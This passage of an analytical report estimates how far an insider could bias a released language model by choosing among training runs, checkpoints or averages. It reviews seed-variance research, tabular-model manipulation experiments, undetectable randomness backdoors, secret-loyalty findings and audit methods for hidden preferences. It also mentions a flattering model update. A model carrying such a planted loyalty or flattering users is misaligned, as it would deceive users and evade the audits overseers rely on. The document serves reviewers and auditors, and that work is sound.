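This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality. He estimates that the runs would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar photographs.

The result has exceptions. When Jordan trained the network only briefly, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. The same was true when he fine-tuned BERT-large, an early language model known to be unstable in fine-tuning. The real differences in accuracy between its runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, ten times that of a smaller version of the model. It is unclear whether today's language models behave more like the stable cases or the unstable ones.

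The most relevant exception is that runs differ more on tests unlike the training data. Jordan trained another network 1,000 times on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation on sketches, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by more than a percentage point in true accuracy. This fits what D'Amour and colleagues found with degraded photographs.

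Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found much larger differences in certified robustness, the share of images for which software could prove that no change below a certain size would alter the model's answer. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars, changing only the seed within each group.

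The digit models had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Their certified robustness at one size of permitted change averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The frost models had standard deviations of 0.198 points in accuracy and up to 11.8 points in robustness.

Le and Cao then copied Jordan's method and compared each model's robustness on two sets of 50 images. For the digit models, the correlation between the two sets was at least 96.6 per cent at every size of change, so seeds that were more robust on one set tended to be more robust on the other. For the frost models, it ranged from 31.1 to 83.4 per cent. Le and Cao conclude that choosing the most robust seed is unsound because its advantage may not carry over to new images. Their warning is fair for frost detection, but their results suggest that the choice would have worked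 well for digits.

The low correlation for the frost models, 31 per cent, is also uncertain. Each set had only 50 images, so chance could shift a model's score by up to about 7 points, which may be more than the real differences between the models. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. Larger sets of images might have shown more persistence.

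Jordan's result and the digit models are compatible. Training pushes every run towards high accuracy on ordinary images, which leaves little room for real differences in accuracy. It doesn't push runs towards any particular level of certified robustness, so they can have large, lasting differences in robustness. A release candidate's small lead on a coding test may therefore disappear on new questions even if its unusual behaviour elsewhere persists. We don't yet know whether political or commercial leanings persist in this way. Liu and colleagues had two sets of survey questions but compared seeds on only one.

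### Is the variation small or large?

Van der Wal and colleagues consider language model training largely stable, and the evidence mostly supports them for average scores on standard tests. Their measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but they attribute this to small and unreliable tests. Itzhak and colleagues found that the fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretrained model.

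D'Amour and colleagues, Le and Cao, and Chang and colleagues all found larger differences in behaviour that the main tests did not measure. This does not mean that every unmeasured trait varies a lot. ResNet-50 copies were about as consistent on photographs with changed brightness as on ordinary ones, at least compared with their scatter on pixelated ones. For one model, Liu and colleagues found a typical deviation in party agreement of only 0.012 after one sequence of training methods and 0.076 after another. Equal benchmark scores are poor evidence that two models share a trait and don't show that they differ in it either, so someone has to measure the trait itself.

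Most of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading companies. *ReScraper* (2026) reports five pretraining runs of a 400-million-weight model, the smallest size it studied. It measured variation only at that size because pretraining is expensive, and describes this as common practice. The largest repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention are ten runs of a 7-billion-weight model by Madaan and colleagues (2024).

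Variation may not shrink as models grow. Big Transfer was more consistent than the smaller ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but less consistent on ObjectNet and when the contrast changed. Chang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at two smaller sizes. The average correlation between pretraining runs was 0.784 with 150 million weights, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with 1 billion. These differences are too small and uneven to extrapolate to a model hundreds of times larger.

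Frontier models also go through much more reinforcement learning than most of the models in these experiments. Liu and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which trains a model on its own sampled answers. Adding GRPO after ordinary fine-tuning raised the typical deviation between seeds on two of their three models, from 0.033 to 0.064 and from 0.023 to 0.064, and lowered it on the third, from 0.042 to 0.025. They suggest that sampling answers during training adds another source of randomness, but three models are too few to show what would happen at a much larger scale.

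Another limitation is the small number of runs. If results follow a bell curve, a standard deviation measured from three runs could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth of the true value to twice the true value. With ten runs, the range narrows to between a little over half the true value and about 1.5 times it. Liu and colleagues used three seeds, but partly compensate by combining results from 11 data mixtures.

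Three runs are even less useful for finding rare outliers. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter models in *PolyPythias* were unusual, and a researcher who trained only three of the ten would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing neither. The unusual runs may be the ones that matter to an insider who needs only one suitable candidate.

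## How far selection alone can shift a model's behaviour

An insider who can only choose among candidates gets, at best, the most favourable one in the pool. How far that candidate lies from an ordinary one depends on how many candidates there are and how much they vary, and can be estimated with school mathematics.

### The most extreme of ten or a hundred models

Suppose a team trains N models independently with the same recipe, and a trait is normally distributed across them with standard deviation σ. The insider picks the model with the strongest trait. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single model falls below a level xσ above the average. The probability that all N models fall below that level is Φ(x)ᴺ. When this is one half, the selected model is equally likely to be above or below the level. For ten models, this gives Φ(x) ≈ 0.933 and x ≈ 1.50, so the selected model has an even chance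 of being more than about 1.5σ above the average.

The average position of the highest model is slightly further out, because the highest model is occasionally very extreme. In standard deviations, it is

N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. Any of the N models could be the highest. The integral takes each possible value x and weights it by the chance that one model lands there and the other N − 1 fall below.

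*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) evaluates a version of this integral for the gap between the highest and lowest values, which averages 3.08σ for ten models and 5.02σ for 100. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the highest model is on average half that distance above the mean, at 1.54σ for ten models and 2.51σ for 100.

Liu and colleagues' party-agreement score, on which 0.5 is neutral, illustrates this. Its standard deviations between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, so 0.05 is a realistic standard deviation. The last three columns of the table give the average shift in the score for the two ends of that range and for 0.05.

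| Models in the pool | Position of the highest | σ = 0.012 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.018 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.171 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.030 | 0.125 | 0.191 |

If the recipe is neutral on average and σ is 0.05, the most Democratic of ten models would score about 0.577 and the most Democratic of 100 about 0.625. Among answers that match one party's majority, the share matching the Democratic one would then rise from 50% to about 58% with ten models and 63% with 100. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on any released model.

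Changing the training data slightly can shift a model's behaviour more than selection can. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on answers that were 60 per cent Democratic, it scored 0.72. An insider who could alter the data that much would have little need to search through 100 models.

Enlarging the pool brings diminishing returns. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the highest of 1,000 models at 3.24σ and the highest of a million at 4.87σ. The paper also gives a formula for how much the highest position varies by chance. For ten models, the standard deviation is 0.59σ, so the shift in the example would typically be between about 0.05 and 0.11.

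The spread among real training runs fits a bell curve fairly well. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best run was 3.5 standard deviations above average and the worst 4.4 below; a bell curve predicts about 3.9 each way for that many runs. Picard also fine-tuned three larger networks with 50 seeds each, and their best runs were 2.1 to 2.5 standard deviations above average, close to the predicted 2.2. These results are for accuracy, and a political or commercial trait may not follow a bell curve.

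### Corrections to the simple calculation

An insider can choose only among candidates that pass the release tests. If passing is unrelated to the trait, N becomes the number that pass. For example, if ten of a team's 100 candidates pass, the available shift is 1.54σ rather than 2.51σ.

A strict tolerance can remove many candidates but reduce the shift much less. Chou and colleagues found 1,972 models within 5 per cent of the reference model's error score in an experiment on applicants for home-equity loans. Only 56 were within 1 per cent, and none were within 0.1 per cent. If these models had been independent draws from a bell curve, cutting the pool by 97 per cent, from 1,972 to 56, would have reduced the largest shift by only about a third, from about 3.4σ to 2.3σ. In another experiment, on data about criminal defendants, however, 30 models were still within 0.1 per cent.

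**Shared history.** Checkpoints from one run have most of their training in common, so their traits are likely to be similar. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in a trait comes from what the candidates share. No choice among them can change that part. The remaining quarter of the variance corresponds to half the standard deviation, so the available shift halves. In general, if any two candidates have a correlation of ρ in the trait, the shift becomes

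shift for independent models × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75 and σ = 0.05, even 100 checkpoints would give an average shift of 0.063, less than the 0.077 from ten independent runs. Chang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.984 between refusal patterns, but that figure cannot directly replace ρ because it compares two models across many prompts and does not describe how one trait varies across a pool.

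A reviewer who doesn't know ρ can still use an upper limit. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives a limit on the expected highest value that holds whether or not the candidates are independent:

σ × √(2 ln N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is 2.15σ for ten candidates and 3.03σ for 100, or 0.107 and 0.152 in the example. It assumes that each candidate's trait value is drawn from the same bell curve. If a trait drifts steadily during training, choosing when to stop could shift it beyond this limit.

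Some traits are correlated with test scores. If the correlation is r, a team that always releases the highest scorer will shift the trait by r times the figure in the table, even if nobody intends it. With r = 0.6 and ten candidates, the shift is 0.046. Something similar may have happened with the GPT-4o update, if users' liking for flattery raised HH's results in the A/B tests.

Among finalists with nearly equal scores, the standard deviation of the trait shrinks to σ√(1 − r²), which is 0.04 when r is 0.6. But the whole group may already lean one way. Suppose ten finalists all score one standard deviation above the recipe's average. Their average party score is 0.03 higher than the recipe's, and choosing the most extreme of them adds about 0.062, for a total shift of 0.092. An insider who wanted the opposite leaning would get a shift of only 0.032. The correction can therefore make the shift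 larger than the simple calculation gives.

**Measurement error.** An insider has to measure the trait before choosing, and may pick a model that was merely lucky on the questions. Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the measurement error. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + σₑ²), and the highest of ten appears to lie 1.54 times that far above the average. On average, only a share σ²/(σ² + σₑ²) of the apparent lead is real. Multiplying the two gives

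real shift = 1.54σ × σ/√(σ² + σₑ²)

If the insider asks 100 questions that count towards the score, σₑ is about 0.05, the same as σ in the example. The best of ten then appears to lead by 0.109, but on new questions its lead would average 0.054. With 1,000 questions, that average rises to 0.073. Asking more questions therefore recovers most of the lead lost to noise, and it costs far less than training another model.

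The size of this correction varies widely between published cases. Among the small image classifiers that Jordan studied, nearly all the spread in accuracy was luck, so the best of ten would appear to lead by 0.23 points but would really lead by about 0.01. For fine-tuned copies of BERT-large, nearly all the spread was real, with a measured standard deviation of 2.24 points and an estimated real standard deviation of 2.08. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.

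In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, much of the variation between runs was probably real, because the choice of questions could not explain all of it. The party scores are harder to judge because Liu and colleagues measured them on part of a set of 200 questions. The scores' standard deviations therefore probably include some noise, and σ = 0.05 may overstate how much models' lasting leanings vary. The same noise affects later statistical tests of a past choice of checkpoint.

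Each correction further reduces the estimated shift. Suppose that ten of 100 checkpoints pass the release tests, half the variance in the trait is shared, and the insider measures the trait with 100 questions. The simple calculation gives a shift of 0.125. Having only ten finalists reduces this to 0.077, accounting for the shared variance reduces it to 0.054, and accounting for measurement error reduces it to 0.031.

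A team that chooses which checkpoints to take forward from pretraining and midtraining, as well as which finished candidate to release, makes several choices, and the resulting shifts in behaviour can add up. A reviewer who counts only the finished candidates could therefore underestimate the total shift.

### Properties that honest training almost never produces

Some properties are simply present or absent. A model either obeys a secret password or doesn't. Let p be the probability that one honest training run produces the property. The probability that at least one of N candidates has it is at most

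N × p

Adding p once for each candidate double-counts cases in which two candidates have the property, so the sum is never lower than the actual chance that at least one has it. The limit therefore holds for related checkpoints as well as independent runs.

If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of having the property, the chance that any of 100 candidates has it is at most one in 10,000. The team would need about 693,000 independent runs for an even chance of finding one. But if the property appears in one run in 20, ten independent runs would include at least one case 40 per cent of the time, and 100 runs would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

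Selection can amplify common leanings but can hardly produce an elaborate secret loyalty. In an invented example, one run in ten favours a certain supplier, one in 100 denies any such preference when asked, and one in 1,000 behaves differently towards government customers. If these tendencies are independent, one run in a million has all three. Chou and colleagues likewise found that, in their much simpler models, selection had smaller effects than changing the weights directly.

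The limit also applies to strong versions of an ordinary leaning. In the example with σ = 0.05, the score of 0.72 that Liu and colleagues got by changing the data is 4.4 standard deviations above neutral. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, about one run in 185,000 would reach 0.72, and a pool of 100 would have at most about a one in 1,800 chance of containing such a model. But few data sets are large enough to check the bell curve at such extremes, and training runs that go wrong could make extreme models more common.

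An insider may also accept any of several hidden behaviours. If 50 would do, each with a probability of one in a million, the limit for 100 candidates rises from one in 10,000 to one in 200. A reviewer should therefore set p to the probability that a candidate has any behaviour the insider would accept, rather than one particular behaviour the reviewer has imagined.

The weak point of the argument is p, the chance that a training run produces the property, because nobody has measured it for secret loyalties. Repeated training can't establish that p is tiny. A property that one run in four produces would still be absent from ten runs about 6 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below one in a million, a researcher would need about three million independent runs with no cases. The belief that p is tiny rests on reasoning about training. Nothing in ordinary data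 would train a model to obey one particular person's password, but such data could easily make a model favour a well-known company.

### What averaging does to the choice

Averaging the weights of all the candidates would remove much of the insider's discretion. If traits average as weights do, the combined model's trait is the mean of its members' traits. With ten independent runs, chance still typically shifts that mean by σ/√10, or 0.016 when σ is 0.05, but the insider can't choose the direction of the shift.

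A developer who can choose which runs to average regains some discretion. A University of Washington table gives the average position at each rank when a sample is ordered from highest to lowest. For ten models, the top three lie at 1.54σ, 1.00σ and 0.66σ, so their mean is 1.07σ. The next table gives the results for other choices from the same ten.

| Models averaged | Mean position | Shift with σ = 0.05 |
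|---|---|---|
| Highest one | 1.54σ | 0.077 |
| Highest two | 1.27σ | 0.064 |
| Highest three | 1.07σ | 0.053 |
| Highest five | 0.74σ | 0.037 |
| All except the lowest | 0.17σ | 0.009 |
| All ten | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out a single run makes little difference, whereas an average of three keeps more than two-thirds of the shift available from a single model. The shift also grows with the size of the original pool. The highest three of 30 average 1.67σ, further out than the highest one of ten. A reviewer told that a release is "an average of three runs" should therefore ask how many runs those three were chosen from.

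Developers can also merge models with unequal weights. Cohere reports in *Command A* that it chose its merge weights by manual search, giving more weight to specialist models in areas where the merge was weak and trying many small changes around the current best set. Raising a specialist's weight usually improved the merge in that area, but the losses elsewhere were much less predictable. A search like this gives a team many more candidates than it has trained models, and legitimate reasons for preferring one of them.

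#### Do traits really average?

Evidence on the assumption is mixed. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models towards opposite extremes of five style attributes, such as polite and impolite. They mixed each pair's fine-tuned weight changes in varying proportions and scored the text that the mixtures generated. Politeness, formality and simplicity changed linearly with the proportions. Sentiment and humour also changed smoothly, but levelled off near one or both extremes.

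Release candidates are usually much more alike than those deliberately opposed models, so a straight-line estimate should work better for them, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. But some behaviour changes abruptly. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) describes mixtures of a model trained on multiple-choice questions and one trained on free-form answers. Most features of their reasoning changed smoothly with the proportions, but on one test several crossed over at around an equal mix, and on a set of mathematics problems nearly all changed dramatically.

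Ordinary repeated runs give more direct evidence. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) studies a model that makes each decision in a single pass. Two runs with different seeds disagreed on 9.5 per cent of test decisions, and their average differed from each of them on 5.2 per cent, just over half that rate. So where the runs disagreed, the average mostly matched one or the other, but on between half a per cent and 1 per cent of decisions it gave an answer that neither had given. An average of four runs differed from its members on 6.5 per cent. Neither kind of average was measurably more accurate than its members.

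The model averaged from four runs in *Project Greenhouse* also performed much like the separate runs. It scored 0.641 and 0.547 on two collections of search tests, only 0.001 and 0.003 above their mean. But when the larger Olmo 3 model's two midtraining runs were averaged, the result scored almost three points higher in maths than the better run. An averaged model's traits might also fall outside the range of the original models, as its maths score did here.

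None of these experiments measured political or commercial leanings in averages of near-equivalent runs. The figure of 1.07σ is a reasonable first estimate, but reviewers should test the averaged model itself. They should also check that the weights in the average are all between zero and one. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that weights moderately outside that range often pushed behaviour past that of the more extreme model before the text deteriorated.

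Averaging also works only for models that share enough of their training. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports mixing two small language models that had the same design but were pretrained separately, and every mixture failed at basic language tasks. A developer therefore can't expect to cancel the quirks of separate pretraining runs by averaging their weights. If the models share pretraining, any leaning that came from it will remain in the average.

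### Randomness that someone has constructed

All these limits assume that chance produced the candidates. An insider who tries 100 seeds gets 100 random draws and can only choose among them. Someone who can design the random numbers used in training may not need to search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, in two simple kinds of model, a trainer who tampers only with the randomness can plant a backdoor (a hidden way to change the model's output) that no efficient test can detect. The proof covers random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer, and it relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

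The limit of N × p does not protect against tampering with the random numbers, because p is calculated on the assumption that they were generated honestly. The proof does not extend to large language models, and nobody knows whether a similar attack on them is possible. But a reviewer who relies on the limit needs to know where the random numbers came from as well as how many models the team trained.

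## Experiments in which a model is chosen for a hidden purpose

The estimates so far depend on assumptions about how traits vary. In November 2026, Chou and colleagues tested selection directly by training thousands of models and searching for ones that gave a particular answer. Their models make predictions from tables of data and do not write text.

### Reversing decisions about individual people

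Chou and colleagues used four public datasets common in fairness research. HELOC contains about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, and the models predict who will repay. COMPAS covers 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the models predict whether police will arrest them again within two years. Adult covers 48,842 people from the 1994 United States census, and the models predict who earns more than $50,000. The German credit data covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the models predict who is a good or bad credit risk.

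The researchers first needed to know what an honest analyst would have chosen. They tried 30 random configurations in each of five model families, four built from decision trees and one a small neural network. They combined each configuration with four calibration options, where calibration adjusts predicted probabilities to match real frequencies. They then added some versions of TabPFN, a model pretrained to work with tables, to the resulting 600 candidates.

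The candidate with the lowest Brier score on validation data became the reference model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If a model gives a borrower an 80 per cent chance of repaying and the borrower repays, the squared difference is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

The researchers then searched as someone with a stake in the result might. They tried 450 configurations per family instead of 30, retrained each family's best model with 20 more seeds, and ran every TabPFN setting with three seeds. They fitted between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset and kept a model as a candidate only if its Brier score was within a set tolerance of the reference model's.

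They measured the result by what they call reach, the percentage of people in the test data for whom at least one remaining model reverses the reference model's decision. The last column of the table shows reach at a tolerance of 1 per cent when the models also had to pass extra checks.

| Dataset | 0.1% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 1%, with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 9.3% |
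| COMPAS | 25.4% | 38.4% | 75.8% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 1.7% | 4.6% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 41.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 35.0% |

Reach adds up the effects of many models, so it can exceed the effect of any one of them. If three models each reverse the decisions about a different ten people out of 100, reach is 30 per cent, although using any one of the models would change only ten decisions. In the German credit data, 26 models together produced the reach of 48.5 per cent. Reach therefore measures the share of decisions someone could reverse if they could pick a new model for each target, as a lender might in a dispute with one customer.

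The people whose outcomes could be changed by the choice of model are probably mostly borderline cases. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (Cavus, 2026) compared near-equivalent models on nine credit datasets. Where the models were on average more than 90 per cent confident, they almost never disagreed. For people close to the cut-off between approval and refusal, the rate of disagreement with the best model rose to between 50 and 80 per cent. A tiny change in predicted probability can reverse the decision for these people.

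The German credit data has only 200 people in its validation set, so chance alone can easily move a Brier score by more than 1 per cent. With a dataset this small, a tolerance that sounds strict may be much smaller than the random error in the score.

The extra checks measured things a regulator might ask about. One tested how well a model ranked people by risk, two tested its calibration, and one compared the rates of favourable decisions for different groups, a comparison New York City requires for automated hiring tools. Together, the checks cut reach by 26 to 28 per cent on three datasets and by 40 per cent on COMPAS.

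The check that reduced reach the most differed between datasets. On HELOC, dropping the ranking check alone would have returned reach almost to its original level. On the German credit data, dropping the calibration checks raised reach by 9.5 percentage points. Cavus cites the German credit result as evidence that adding calibration checks increases reach, but the increase came from removing them.

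None of the checks tested the decision that the searcher wanted to change. They helped only by shrinking the pool, and a release team that adds another general benchmark should expect a similarly partial benefit. Chou and colleagues also tried changing a finished model's internal values directly, which could reverse almost any single decision.

### Changing an estimate about climate change

Chou and colleagues also searched for models that would change one overall number. They used records of 17,910 days of wildfire in California between 2003 and 2020. On 380 of those days, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. The models learned to predict such growth from the weather, vegetation and terrain, and then repeated their predictions with temperature and dryness set to estimated pre-industrial levels. The share of the risk due to climate change is

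1 − (predicted chance in the pre-industrial climate ÷ observed chance today)

The observed chance is 380 in 17,910, or 2.12 per cent. The reference model's estimate of the pre-industrial chance was about 1.44 per cent, so the share of the risk attributed to climate change was 0.32.

Among the 3,200 candidates, models within 1 per cent of the reference model's Brier score put the share attributed to climate change anywhere from −0.11 to 0.48. The lowest value would mean that climate change had made extreme fires slightly rarer, which the researchers call physically implausible. Extra checks narrowed the range to 0.01 to 0.32, so a company facing a claim for climate damages could no longer choose a model in which climate change made extreme fires rarer, but it could still find one that reduced its share of the blame almost to zero.

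The researchers had to loosen one of these checks because their original rule for ranking accuracy would have excluded every wildfire model, including the reference. The change was reasonable, but it shows that even with a fixed set of tests, someone may still have to decide afterwards what counts as a pass.

This experiment resembles the language model problem more closely than the credit decisions do. A single model produces the estimate, so the searcher can't use a different one for each case. The validation data also can't show which estimate is right, because nobody observed those fires in a pre-industrial climate. Similarly, a benchmark of mathematics and coding can't be used to determine how often a model should recommend a particular supplier.

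### Trying to settle disagreements between models

If two equally accurate models disagree about a borrower, it might be possible to find out which is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein proposed a procedure called Reconcile for this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). It finds a group of people on whom the two models disagree, compares both models' predictions with what happened to that group, and corrects one of the models. It repeats this until few large disagreements remain. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), each correction can only make the models more accurate.

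Suppose one model gives a group of borrowers an average 40 per cent chance of default and the other gives them 60 per cent. If 57 per cent of the group defaulted, Reconcile raises the first model's predictions for the group by 17 points, which leaves the two averages three points apart.

Chou and colleagues tested whether this would undo a manipulated choice. For each person, they paired the reference model with the near-equivalent model that most confidently reversed its decision. For comparison, they calculated the average result for a partner picked at random from the near-equivalent models. The table shows how often both corrected models ended up with the reversed decision and how often they still disagreed.

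| Dataset | Reversed, chosen partner | Reversed, random partner | Still disagreed, chosen partner | Still disagreed, random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 6.5% | 1.1% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| COMPAS | 31.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult | 8.6% | 1.3% | 71.1% | 16.2% |
| German credit | 41.9% | 19.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |

A deliberately chosen model produced the result the manipulator wanted two to seven times as often as a randomly chosen one. Much of that advantage existed before Reconcile ran, because a randomly chosen model often already agrees with the reference model. The researchers kept those cases on purpose because they considered finding a model that disagrees to be part of what the manipulator gains by choosing.

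The paper presents these percentages as shares of everyone in the test data, but a rate of 71.1 per cent on Adult seems inconsistent with a reach of 4.6 per cent on the same dataset. The figures may count only people whose decision some model could reverse. The comparison between chosen and random partners is more informative than the rate for either alone.

Reconcile would help little with the two hypothetical models that favour a cloud supplier to different degrees. It needs a later outcome, such as a repaid loan, to show which model was closer to the truth. A recommendation, a choice of words or a political emphasis usually has no such outcome.

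### Earlier work on selective choices

The idea of exploiting a choice among models or tests is older than these experiments. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes the risk that a company will justify an unfair model with a misleadingly fair explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found explanations that were less than half as unfair as the original model but still matched more than 81 per cent of its decisions on COMPAS and at least 90 per cent on three other datasets.

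Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe a related abuse in which an analyst tries many groups or many definitions of fairness and reports only the favourable results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that evaluating the same model in different ways can give widely different fairness scores.

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) defines D-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, as picking a model because it looks fair on one sample, when it may not be fair on others. The paper adds that developers can do this by accident. D-hacking changes which model is chosen, whereas in fairwashing and fairness hacking the model stays the same and the public gets a flattering account of it.

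In an experiment on mortgage data from Boston, researchers trained four types of model on ten random splits of the data and measured the gap in favourable decisions between men and women. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an average gap of about 20 percentage points, roughly twice that of the other types. But on one split its gap was only 6.74 points, the smallest of the four. A lender who reported only that split could have presented logistic regression as the fairest type of model, despite its having the largest average gap.

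That low score was partly luck, much like the accuracy of the best seeds in Jordan's experiments. Such luck is enough for someone who only needs to pass a test once, but an insider who wants a model to keep favouring a supplier after release needs a lasting difference, which is harder to find.

Ganesh and colleagues had already warned that developers could use the choice among equally good models to get round regulation. But Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, recommend searching such models for the fairest one to reduce discrimination. They found that the fairest of a set of near-equivalent models was much fairer than one picked at random. Evidence that a team tested every finalist for some bias is therefore consistent with either a good or a bad motive.

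### What carries over to language models

Language models also have traits that release tests don't score, so the basic mechanism should carry over, but the effects may differ in size. Chou and colleagues varied the model family, the treatment of missing values, the input features, the calibration and the seed. Finalists for a language model release usually share an architecture and much of their training data, and often come from the same pretraining run. On COMPAS and German credit, only 100 of the 2,398 fits were repeats of a family's best model with only the seed changed, and the paper doesn't report reach separately for those 100.

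A result from another setting suggests that choosing among seeds alone would achieve less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Picking the best seed instead of a typical one improved a probe's score by 0.011 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the best design instead of the simplest improved it by 0.109, about ten times as much. But developers train probes to do well on that score, and seeds could matter more for a trait that nobody trains for.

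A lender in a dispute also needs only a small change in one prediction to reverse a borderline decision. An insider at a language model developer who wants to raise a supplier's share of recommendations from 50 to 62 per cent needs a single model, used by everyone, that shifts recommendations in the same direction across many conversations. The reach of 48.5 per cent on German credit is therefore almost no help in estimating how biased the worst of ten language model checkpoints would be.

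The experiments may understate the problem in one respect, because a language model has far more behaviors that release tests don't cover than a credit model has. Chou and colleagues caution that language models may behave differently from the models they studied.

### Checkpoints from a run already trained to be biased

In *Distill to Detect*, a July 2026 study, researchers trained models to prefer either owls or the soft drink Fanta. They audited a checkpoint that showed the preference when asked about the subject but not in unrelated conversation, so their choice of checkpoint affected only how visible the bias was.

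The study's purpose was to find such biases without knowing their subject in advance. The auditor needs both the suspect model and the original model it was made from. The auditor trains a small add-on to the original to imitate the suspect's word probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly learns the most consistent one. If that difference is a hidden preference, the original model with the add-on tends to express it openly, and an ordinary audit is more likely to detect it.

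The researchers tested this with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and looks for problems. They gave it instructions about preferences of this general type but did not name the subject. The table shows the share of audits that found the bias.

| Model | Hidden preference | Suspect model alone | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | Owls | 37% | 70% |
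| Llama, 3 billion weights | Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Fanta | 8% | 47% |

The method helped every time, although on Qwen3 more than half of the audits still missed the bias. With the add-on to the Llama model, a second automated auditor found the owl preference in 30 per cent of audits instead of 13 and the Fanta preference in 67 per cent instead of 17. Larger add-ons were much less effective because they could also copy the suspect's tendency to hide the preference. After the researchers trained a biased Llama model on mathematics, 28 of 30 audits with the add-on still found its preference for owls.

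It is unclear how well this would work on a bias that arose by chance. The experiments used strong preferences, and in one of them the suspect model named the owl in 94 per cent of its answers to direct questions. The researchers also introduced the biases by a method that closely matches how the add-on works, and they expect weaker results for biases introduced in other ways. Two honestly trained finalists may differ in hundreds of small ways, and a slight lean towards one supplier may not be the most consistent difference.

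The study acknowledges that very weak biases could escape detection but considers them unlikely to affect behaviour much. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but across a million requests to recommend a cloud supplier, a bias of 12 percentage points towards one company would produce 120,000 extra recommendations for it.

### Whether an insider would bother

Chou and colleagues think that people have good reason to manipulate the choice of model, most obviously in court, where each side wants a favourable estimate. They also point out that a bank may prefer a model that gives lower estimates of its risks. They accept that it may be impossible to tell how often such manipulation happens.

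An insider at an AI company may have more powerful options than choosing among checkpoints. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models and that these loyalties can evade audits based on conversation alone. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) concerns loyalties that act only under private conditions. An insider choosing among honestly trained checkpoints could almost never find one with such a loyalty.

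*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for foreign states among the reasons an insider might go rogue. A saboteur would gain little from releasing a model that is only slightly more biased than the alternatives, but someone with shares in the company it favours could gain a great deal.

Training a loyalty into a model is also harder than choosing a checkpoint. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that an individual researcher would probably need substantial help from AI to do it. The loyalty would also have to survive any later training. But the essay mentions two studies in which trained loyalties worked as intended, so the difficulty may not protect developers for long.

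Choosing a biased checkpoint avoids some of these problems because it requires no altered data or code and happens near the end of training, when few remaining steps could remove the bias. But companies keep updating their models after release, so a bias that arose by chance could disappear in the next version. The insider would then have to find another suitable checkpoint and again persuade colleagues to choose it.

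The essay also notes that an attacker would often want to check whether a loyalty had taken hold, so some way of detecting it must exist. This applies even more strongly to selection, because the insider has to measure the trait in several candidates before choosing one. Measuring a small lean takes hundreds of questions per model. Colleagues might notice the tests, although someone whose job is evaluation could run them without attracting attention.

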